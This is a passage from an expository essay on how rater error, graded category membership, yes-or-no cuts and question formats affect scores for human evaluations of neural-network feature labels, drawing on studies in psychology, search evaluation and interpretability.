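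In the example with one rater, 13.74 per cent of answers are yes, and (0.1374 − 0.13) / (0.87 − 0.13) gives the correct prevalence of 1 per cent. But if the researcher believes that f is 12 per cent instead of the true 13, the estimate becomes 2.3 per cent and the corrected precision falls from 1 to 0.43. If they believe that f is 14 per cent, the estimated prevalence is negative. The correction is exact in theory, but for rare categories a small test cannot measure the error rate accurately enough.

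Even much lower error rates can be a problem when positives are rare. Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1 per cent of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all detections false. They recommend estimating error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the main one, because the items that the main sample is more likely to include may be harder than average.

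People's error rates also change with prevalence. In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. Specialists had already established the right answers. When only 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average. Larger panels deciding by majority vote missed even more, because voting makes errors more common when individuals are wrong more than half the time.

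The students made fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so assuming a fixed error rate of 13 per cent in both directions may understate precision and overstate recall. If raters miss half the members of a category with a prevalence of 1 per cent and wrongly accept 2 per cent of non-members, recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.20.

Epping and colleagues reduced misses in a later field experiment by adding practice images, half of them cancerous, with feedback on the answers. Reducing misses this way makes sense in medicine, where missing a cancer can be dangerous, but it could do more harm than good for a feature label. If misses fell to 25 per cent and false yeses rose to 5 per cent, recall would improve to 0.75 but precision would fall to 0.13.

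Independent mistakes usually make a label look worse than it is, but mistakes that raters share with the network can make it look better. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) showed this with simulated data. It compared a classifier that did no better than a coin toss with reference answers that were wrong 30 per cent of the time, with errors that tended to match the classifier's. If the two classes are equally common and every error in the reference answers matches one of the classifier's, the correlation between the classifier's answers and the reference answers is 0.6. Similarly, if a unit responds to dead leaves shaped like lizards and hurried raters mistake the same leaves for lizards, the label "lizard" could get credit for inputs that show no lizard.

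### What extra raters cannot settle

Suppose a careful person has a 60 per cent chance of accepting darts as a sport, and raters slip on 13 per cent of their answers. The expected share of yes votes is 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.13, or 0.574. The standard error of that share is about 16 percentage points with ten raters and 1.6 with a thousand. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the expected share for slips and recovers the original 60 per cent, since (0.574 − 0.13) / 0.74 = 0.6. More raters would make that estimate more precise without moving it towards 0 or 1.

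A large panel's majority vote will turn 0.6 into a yes almost every time, but the verdict is less stable for items closer to 0.5. If 52 per cent of people accept a text, a panel of 101 will reject it about a third of the time. If exactly half accept it, the verdict is equally likely to be yes or no for any odd number of raters.

Raters recruited from the same place may also differ from the wider population in the same direction. If any two raters' departures from the population's average answer have a correlation of ρ, n raters provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred raters are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than five. A hundred students from one university may therefore give a precise estimate of how students there use the word "sport", but a much less reliable one of how the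 wider population uses it.

Borderline cases limit how exactly recall can be measured. Suppose 100 texts activate a unit labeled "sports". Of these, 80 clearly fit the label, 15 are borderline and 5 clearly do not fit. Recall is 0.80 if none of the borderline texts count and 0.95 if all of them do. More raters will narrow this range only if they reveal that some of the 15 looked borderline because of careless answers. Reporting recall for such a label to three decimal places, such as 0.873, is therefore more precise than the yes-or-no question allows.

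### Moving the cut

Where raters place the cut between yes and no can change a score even if they make no mistakes and agree completely about degrees of membership. For example, a unit might have zero activation on 99 per cent of inputs. On the rest, its activation is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and always equals the input's graded membership in the category, so the unit follows the category as closely as possible.

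Suppose raters must answer yes or no, and all of them use the same degree of membership as the cutoff for yes. The unit counts as active whenever its activation is above 0.

| Lowest membership that gets a yes | Active inputs accepted | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | all | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 |
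| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 |

If raters move the cut from just above 0 to one half, recall falls from 1 to 0.5 while correlation rises from 0.86 to 0.92. The label would look much worse by recall and slightly better by correlation, although neither the unit nor the label has changed. Correlation is highest when the cut is at about one third. If the researcher used the degrees of membership without rounding them to yes or no, the correlation would be exactly 1.

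Correlation is fairly stable in the middle of the table because both moderate cuts separate strong activations from the 99 per cent of inputs that don't activate the feature. It falls quickly once the cut is so high that many strongly activating inputs get a "no". Using correlation instead of recall therefore gives a researcher some protection against small differences in strictness, but little against raters who accept only the best examples.

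*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes how such cuts weaken the correlation between two quantities that both follow a bell curve. Splitting one quantity at its average multiplies the correlation by 0.798, so a true correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32. Splitting both reduces the same 0.40 to 0.26. In a statistical test, splitting one quantity loses about as much information as discarding 36 per cent of the sample.

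The loss increases as the cut moves away from the average. Their formula multiplies the correlation by h / √(pq), where p and q are the shares on either side of the cut and h is the height of the bell curve there. If only the top 10 per cent count as yes, the factor is 0.59, and if only the top 1 per cent do, it is 0.27. These factors do not apply directly to sparse autoencoder features, because the activations of a feature that is silent on 99 per cent of inputs look nothing like a bell curve. In the example above, a cut that accepted 1 per cent of all inputs multiplied the correlation by 0.86 rather than 0.27.

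A cut can also raise a correlation by luck. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 cases each from a population with a true correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its median increased the correlation in 2,430 of them. Trying several cuts and keeping the best would exploit this luck. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) warn medical researchers never to do this, because it exaggerates differences and makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the unified study of metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues avoided the most direct version of this problem by tuning their activation thresholds on separate units.

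A yes-or-no cut can be useful for a label such as "contains a prime number", because an example either fits the label or doesn't, and the cut may remove some measurement error.

### Asking the same question again

If an item gets a yes with probability q, two independent answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), because yes then no and no then yes each have probability q(1 − q). Here q is a person's chance of saying yes when the same person answers twice, or the share of people who would say yes when two different people answer.

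| Probability of a yes | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

If 60 per cent of people accept darts, two people chosen at random will disagree about it almost half the time, however carefully they answer. A quality check that dismisses raters for disagreeing with others on such items would remove people more or less at random.

A score is more repeatable than the answers behind it, because independent changes partly cancel out. If d is the share of answers that change when a researcher repeats the questions, and recall rests on one answer for each of k active inputs, the standard error from changed answers alone is √(d / (2k)). The Princeton students changed 12 per cent of their answers after a month. At that rate, recall from 20 inputs has a standard error of 0.055. The difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of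 about 0.08, so a change from 0.80 to 0.90 would not be unusual. Choosing new inputs for the second round would add variation, raising the standard error to about 0.09 for a recall near 0.80.

The formula assumes that people change their minds about each input independently. In the earlier example of 100 active texts with 15 borderline cases, if each borderline case has an even chance of a yes in each round, seven or eight answers will change on average, but the difference between the two recalls will have a standard deviation of less than 0.03. If the rater instead becomes more lenient between rounds, or another rater takes over, all 15 answers may change from no to yes, which would raise recall by 0.15. A repeat test should therefore report both the share of changed answers and the change in the score.

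### Reporting a range

A researcher can show how much a score depends on strictness by calculating it with different cutoffs for how many judges must say yes, while keeping the inputs and the activation threshold the same. A strict cutoff counts an input as fitting the label only if nearly all judges say yes, a majority cutoff if more than half do, and a lenient cutoff if at least a sizeable minority do.

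Suppose a researcher is choosing between the labels "sports" and "ball games" for a unit with 100 active texts. As before, 80 of those texts are clearly about sport and 15 are borderline. Among the inactive texts, 20 clearly fit "sports" and 40 are borderline. "Ball games" is a narrower label with fewer borderline cases. The table gives the number of texts that count as fitting each label, followed by the intersection over union.

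| Cut | "Sports": active, inactive | Score | "Ball games": active, inactive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 20 | 0.67 | 70, 10 | 0.64 |
| Majority | 88, 35 | 0.65 | 72, 13 | 0.64 |
| Lenient | 95, 60 | 0.59 | 74, 16 | 0.64 |

"Sports" scores higher at the strict and majority cuts, but "ball games" scores higher at the lenient one. The score for "sports" falls as the cut becomes more lenient because most of its borderline texts do not activate the unit. Its recall rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.61. A researcher who reported only the majority vote would call "sports" the better label by 0.01 or 0.02, a result the other cuts do not support.

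This evidence doesn't show which label is better. If one label scored higher at every shared cut, it would be better for any rater who was equally strict about both. But people who are strict about one category are only slightly more likely to be strict about another, as the Leuven students showed. A safer test is whether one label's lowest score exceeds the other's highest. That ranking would hold even if raters were strict about "sports" and lenient about "ball games". The researcher should also calculate scores at intermediate cuts, because a label's highest or lowest score may occur there, as happened with the correlation in the earlier example.

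The lenient cut is useful only if careless answers are rare. With three raters who each err 13 per cent of the time, a clear non-member gets at least one yes 34 per cent of the time. Counting every input with at least one yes would then mostly measure carelessness. A researcher could use more careful raters, or have someone re-examine the accepted inputs that affect the score most. Dobi and colleagues do something similar at Pinterest when the measured amount of rule-breaking content suddenly changes. Their experts find that false positives are usually close to the limits of the policy. Pinterest can still count them as errors because it has a written policy, which a bare label such as "sports" lacks.

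Search engine researchers can estimate how often two systems would swap ranks. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had three sets of human judgments about which texts answered each search query. They repeatedly picked one annotator's judgments for each query, recalculated every system's score, and counted how often each of two systems scored higher. They also compared the highest, lowest and average judgment for each text, which resembles the lenient and strict cuts.

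For feature labels, it would be better to draw raters with all their answers than to draw a separate answer for each input. Drawing answers separately would mix strict and lenient people within every simulated panel, averaging out their differences and making the scores look more stable than they are. The simulation should also use the same raters and inputs for both labels, so that an unusually difficult set of texts does not count against only one of them.

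### Whether rankings survive

A researcher who wants to know which labelling method is best may not need exact scores. If strict raters lower every method's score by about the same amount, the methods' ranking will not change. Search engine researchers have long relied on this argument. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that different people's judgments produced very similar rankings of search systems, even though they often disagreed about individual documents.

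Parry and colleagues repeated the test with newer search systems, shorter texts and four grades of relevance. The overlap between annotators' judgments was 0.15, compared with 0.36 in the earlier research. Even so, the rankings agreed about as closely as before, with a Kendall's tau of 0.897 compared with 0.890. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, so 0.897 means that about 95 per cent of pairs were in the same order.

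Some systems still dropped sharply under the new judgments. The best systems had also become hard to distinguish from people by score. When Parry and colleagues scored the human annotators as if they were search systems, the annotators reached about 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the leading systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A higher score might only mean that a system had learned the original annotators' preferences. Scores for feature labels probably have a similar ceiling, which a researcher could estimate by checking how well one rater's answers predict another's.

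The number of competitors also matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts' and crowdworkers' judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better. On items where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time, yet they ranked the six chatbots identically. Jha then calculated how much the identical rankings depended on luck. When one group was swapped for the other, the change in the gap between two chatbots had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Two of the six were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38 per cent chance of changing places.

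| Chatbots in the ranking | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

These figures assume that the chatbots' scores are evenly spaced over the same range and that the shifts are independent. Real scores tend to cluster, which would make changes even more likely. The same reasoning applies to labelling methods, which are likely to keep a large lead when the raters change but may lose a small one. In the 2025 version of their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues described the order of methods as stable. On ResNet-50, however, DnD ranked fourth of the five in automated scoring and second in human votes with a uniform prior, a change within the margin of error.

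Rankings of methods are also safer than rankings of individual labels, because a method's score is an average over many units and accidental errors on single labels tend to cancel. Oikarinen and colleagues expected their procedure with two raters and a uniform prior to miss the true correlation for one neuron by about 16 per cent on average. For a label with a true correlation of 0.20, that is an error of about 0.03, so a label at 0.22 could not reliably be ranked against it. Averaging over 100 neurons makes comparisons of methods much more precise, but it does not help someone choosing a label for one neuron.

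Averaging also does not remove errors that consistently favour one method. In the example of "sports" and "ball games", lenient raters helped the narrower label. If one method usually produces broad, vague labels and another produces narrow ones, a change in the raters' strictness will favour the same method on unit after unit. Larger samples would then give a very stable ranking that still depended on who the raters were. *STABLEVAL* (2026) measures how stable a ranking is by whether it stays the same across different subsets of the annotators. This is a useful check for accidental variation, but subsets of one lenient group cannot show how a strict group would rank the methods.

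Some decisions depend on the score itself, because the best of five labels may still be a poor one. A researcher may want to know whether a label is good enough to use for monitoring a model, or what share of features have a label that passes some minimum. Annotation errors can shift scores while barely changing rankings, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which estimated how much evidence language models require before they act. When the researchers added random errors to the annotations at the rate they had observed, the rankings of models stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.98, but every model's estimated threshold moved towards acting on less evidence.

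## What changes when the question is asked differently

Some of the disagreement and inexactness might come from the question rather than the raters. A rater asked whether a text fits the label "sports" doesn't know what the answer is for, cannot express doubt, and has to choose how strict to be. Researchers have tried changing each of these conditions, mostly outside interpretability and with mixed results.

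### Telling raters what the answer is for

People might count a television as furniture when arranging a living room but not when planning the electrical outlets. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that categories look vague largely because experiments leave out such purposes, so each participant imagines a different one. If so, explaining the purpose of a judgment would be an easy way to reduce split votes.

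Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested this at the University of Chicago in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (2006). Three groups of 20 students judged 24 items in each of eight categories, then judged them again three to four weeks later. One group received no context. Another read practical scenarios, such as making a library index in which people could easily find things. The third read technical scenarios, such as deciding what a government agency should fund as a sport.

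| Context | Answers against the majority | Same answer at retest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 90% |
| Practical | 17.1% | 91% |
| Technical | 18.0% | 89% |

The differences were not statistically significant. The experiment had a better than 97 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in disagreement, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

A second experiment tested whether the students had ignored the scenarios. Forty new students explained each scenario aloud and spent a minute considering how they would decide. Disagreement was again 17 per cent with practical scenarios, but 21 per cent with technical ones. Recordings showed that the students understood the task and mostly planned to rely on gut feeling. A few looked for defining features in the technical scenarios but did not apply them systematically. Hampton and colleagues suggest that the extra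 disagreement may have come from students making up different rules. Telling raters to be fair and consistent without giving them a rule could therefore increase disagreement.

Context did help in one case, when students classified tools for a department store's stock database. Disagreement was 17 per cent, compared with 24 per cent without a context. But the correlation between yes votes and typicality fell from about 0.95 to 0.86, apparently because students were asking which department would sell the item. In the same scenario, they were less willing to call a refrigerator or a telephone furniture. They agreed more about tools because the store already had a classification they could use. Raters who learn that a label describes a unit in a neural network have no such classification.

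A context can also change which items people accept without making them agree. When students judged sports with no context or for a funding decision, skill counted for more than it did in typicality ratings. This favoured darts and billiards over jogging and aerobics. Skill did not get this extra weight when students judged sports for a library index, but disagreement was still 19 per cent, compared with 23 per cent without a context and 24 per cent for funding.

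### Letting raters say "not sure"

The threshold model predicts that adding a "not sure" option won't make answers more consistent. A rater who recognises chess as a borderline case could answer "not sure" every time, instead of guessing yes one month and no the next. But three possible answers require two thresholds, one above "not sure" and one below it, and an item close to either may fall on different sides on different days.

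In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) asked 32 students in London to judge 150 statements about categories, general knowledge and their own lives, and to judge them again a week later. Half the students could answer only true or false. The others could also say that they were not completely sure. Because three options offer more ways to change an answer, the researchers reduced them to two before comparing the groups. They measured how often people stuck to "definitely true" rather than any other answer, did the same for "definitely false", and averaged the results.

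| Statements | Consistency with two answers | Consistency with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Category membership | 82% | 81% |
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Own life | 88% | 86% |

In a larger experiment with 62 students and 132 category items, consistency was 83.2 per cent with two answer options and 83.6 per cent with three. The experiment had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference, so this is strong evidence that the extra option does not make category judgments more consistent.

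Hampton and colleagues explain the contrast by what people find in memory. Someone who knows nothing relevant to a factual question will still know nothing a week later. When people judge a category statement about chess, they know a good deal that is relevant and have to weigh it up again each time. Students repeated 80 per cent of their "not sure" answers about general knowledge, but only about half of those about category statements. Between 4 and 7 per cent of category judgments even went from a definite yes to a definite no, or the reverse.

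A "not sure" option is still useful for finding inputs that raters know too little about. The researchers expect stable "not sure" answers about whether a euglena is an animal, because most people have never heard of one. A text about an obscure regional game might get the same response, and a researcher could then explain the game or find a rater who knows it.

Offering a third answer also shows how much a vote depends on strictness. In the larger experiment, 42 per cent of answers accepted chess as a sport when students had to say yes or no. With three options, 23 per cent were "definitely yes", 37 per cent "maybe" and 40 per cent "definitely no". The entry for chess in the concept vector could therefore be 0.23 if only "definitely yes" counts, or 0.60 if "maybe" counts too. A researcher could calculate a label's score both ways from a single round of questions.

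### Choosing between two texts

A researcher can avoid thresholds by showing a rater the label with two texts and asking which is more likely to activate the unit. In the earlier "sports" example, the strict and the lenient rater disagreed about three of the four active texts. But if each active text appears next to the one about gardening, both will choose the active text, because even chess is more like a sport than gardening is.

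The Rasch model shows why strictness drops out. Suppose a rater with threshold θ judges two texts at positions β₁ and β₂ and accepts exactly one of them. The odds that it is the first are:

e^(α(β₁ − θ)) / e^(α(β₂ − θ)) = e^(α(β₁ − β₂))

The threshold cancels, so the odds depend on the texts only through the distance between them. With α equal to 1, chess at 5 and gardening at 1.5, the odds favour chess by 33 to 1 for any rater.

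*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a two-choice test to compare its method of labelling sparse autoencoder features with four others. The method trains a language model to prefer labels that lead to texts activating the feature. Three annotators each judged 50 features. In each pair of texts, one activated the feature strongly, while the other had a similar meaning but did not activate it. The last column gives an estimate of how many pairs the annotators could decide from the labels, assuming they guessed on the rest and got half of those right.

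| Source of the labels | Correct out of 50 | Pairs settled by the label |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 | 24% |

Guessing would give 25 correct answers, so the default labels were not much help. SAEExplainer's lead of nearly 13 over them is too large to be luck, but with only 50 features, its lead of three over Claude could be luck.

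A two-choice test can hide that a label is too broad. Suppose a unit is active on one text in 1,000, and its label fits all of those texts but fits one text in 100 overall. Only a tenth of the texts that fit the label activate the unit, so precision is 0.1. If each pair contains one active text and one random inactive text, the label will fit the inactive one less than 1 per cent of the time. A rater who guesses when both texts fit will still be right on about 99.5 per cent of pairs.

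The similar texts that He and colleagues used make the test much harder to pass with a broad label. For instance, "leisure activities" fits both chess and gardening, so a rater would have to guess. But the score also depends on how similar the researcher makes the second text, so results from studies that choose it differently are not comparable.

A label that is too narrow can also score well when raters choose between two texts. A rater given the label "tennis" and texts about football and gardening will probably choose the football text, even though it does not fit the label. A two-choice score therefore cannot replace recall or precision.

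### Ratings on a scale

A scale lets raters express degrees, but researchers often reduce it to two answers afterwards. In *From Input to Output*, two annotators rated explanations of 40 features on a five-point scale. Each explanation connected what activates a feature with what the feature makes the model more likely to write. The annotators rated how plausible that connection was, not whether inputs fit a label, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a pass.

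Agreement was high both on the full scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.841, and after the cut to pass or fail, with an ordinary kappa of 0.826. However, the two kappas treat disagreements differently. The weighted version squares the distance between ratings, so a difference of one point counts only a sixteenth as much as a difference of four. After the cut, a 3 and a 4 count as a full disagreement, while a 1 and a 3 count as agreement. The researchers chose features with low, middle and high automatic scores, so many of the verdicts were probably easy. Cutting the scale could lower agreement more in a set of mostly borderline explanations.

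The annotators agreed less when they were asked whether a feature's inputs and outputs expressed the same concept, different but related concepts, or concepts with no clear connection. They chose the same option for 70 per cent of features, with a kappa of 0.576. So two people can agree that an explanation is good enough but disagree about what kind of relationship it describes.

People who are offered a scale often use only its ends. In their third experiment from 2006, Hampton and colleagues gave 40 students boxes for "not at all" and "completely", with seven degrees of membership in between, and told them to use the end boxes whenever membership seemed all-or-none. Even for items of middling typicality, students chose an intermediate degree only 25 to 30 per cent of the time, and five students never did. Most of the gradation in a group's votes may therefore come from combining people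 who each see membership as a yes-or-no question.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that models rating chatbot answers from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10 gave mostly high scores. When they rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. Judging whether a text fits a label is a different task, but researchers who have a model do it on a scale should check for both problems.

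Describing each point on a scale in words helps only if the descriptions are in order. *From Input to Output* instructed its model judge to give a 1 if nothing supported the proposed connection and a 2 if the evidence contradicted it. A rater could reasonably think a contradicted explanation deserves the lower score.

### Probabilities as answers

Researchers who study concept labels in images have tried to record doubt directly, using probabilities called soft labels. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies models that first predict a bird's attributes, such as its wing colour, and then its species. A person can correct the predicted attributes to improve the result. In the standard dataset, annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To turn these answers into soft labels, the researchers had to choose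 a probability for "probably", and their choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically.

They therefore asked 89 people to estimate probabilities. Each person annotated two photographs, selecting the plausible values for each of 28 attributes and dragging a bar to show how likely each value was, which produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. People tended to set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by ignoring less likely options and rounding near-certainty up to certainty. The comparison with the "correct" answers is only approximate, because those were averages of earlier annotations for the whole species and might not match an individual photograph.

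A rater who answers 60 per cent for a feature label may be unsure whether a text is about darts or archery, or may know that it is about darts and consider darts 60 per cent of a sport. A clearer text would remove the uncertainty in the first case but would not change the answer in the second. Asking raters to estimate how many other people would say yes avoids this ambiguity, but the Kidd laboratory's experiment showed that people are bad at making such estimates.

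### When both answers are defensible

A researcher can ask raters which answers would be reasonable instead of how strongly they lean towards yes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual forced choice with a format in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a rater can choose yes, no or both.

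Forced choice loses information about the people who would have chosen both. Let y be the share of people who consider only yes reasonable, b the share who consider both answers reasonable, and s the chance that someone in the second group says yes when forced to choose. If nobody makes careless mistakes:

share of yes votes = y + s × b

Suppose 40 per cent of raters say chess is a sport. It might be that 40 per cent think only yes is reasonable and 60 per cent think only no is. Or it might be that 10 per cent think only yes is reasonable, 30 per cent think only no is, and the other 60 per cent would accept either answer but say yes half the time. The votes are the same in both cases, but if a model judge says yes, 60 per cent of raters find its answer unreasonable in the first case and only 30 per cent do in the second.

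Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether text was toxic. The judge that looked best under the usual validation method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected with a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. When people and models have to pick one answer, they can resolve the same ambiguity differently, so their rate of agreement can overstate or understate how good a judge is.

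Their model assumes s is the same for every rater. This is doubtful for feature labels, because a strict rater may say no to every defensible case and a lenient rater may say yes to all of them. Forced choices would then depend on the mix of strict and lenient raters on the panel, and a correction based on one value of s would not carry over to another panel.

A simpler option is to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The experiments with "not sure" suggest that raters are unlikely to use "maybe" more consistently than yes or no. But it would distinguish texts that people firmly disagree about from texts for which most people could accept either answer.

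### Writing a rule for borderline inputs

Raters will agree more about chess if they have a rule for classifying it. Suppose an activity counts as a sport only if someone can win. Raters who follow this rule will accept tennis, darts and chess but not hiking, so the label's recall in the running example is 0.75. If the rule instead requires physical effort, they will accept tennis and hiking, and recall is 0.5. They may also have to accept gardening, which none of the ten original raters considered a sport.

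Both panels could be almost unanimous, so high agreement cannot show which rule is closer to what people mean by "sports". Each rule replaces the everyday concept with one the researcher has stipulated, much as the students in the department-store scenario replaced "tool" with whatever the tool department sells. This works well for finding out exactly what a unit responds to, but badly for finding out whether an ordinary reader would understand the unit from the word "sports".

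Rules also have borderline cases. Raters could disagree about whether anyone wins at mountaineering, or about how much effort is enough. A researcher can add instructions as these cases turn up, but should not choose the instructions by looking at which test texts activate the unit.

### Which format suits which kind of disagreement

If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, yes-or-no questions are adequate. A researcher can collect several votes, combine them with Bayes' rule, and add a "not sure" option for inputs that require special knowledge. A scale would be less useful, since a careless rater can make mistakes on a five-point scale as easily as on a yes-or-no question.

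If membership is graded, the share of yes votes is a reasonable measure, and answers such as "definitely" and "maybe" show how that share changes under a stricter or looser standard. Asking which of two examples fits the label better is a better test of whether activations follow the same order as people's judgments, because strict and lenient raters should give the same answers.

A rating scale is risky when something can fully belong to a category without being typical of it. A rater might give a penguin 3 out of 5 as a bird because it is an unusual one, and the researcher would mistake this for partial membership. It is safer to ask whether the penguin is a bird, and to give raters the rule for membership or consult an expert if they might not know.

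When raters use different criteria, averaging their answers hides the difference in every question format. Verheyen and Storms needed many answers from the same people to find their groups, but a few two-choice questions might be enough for a first check. A difference in strictness cannot explain why one rater consistently picks hiking over darts as the better example of a sport and another consistently picks darts. If many raters differ like this, the researcher should split the label before collecting more votes.
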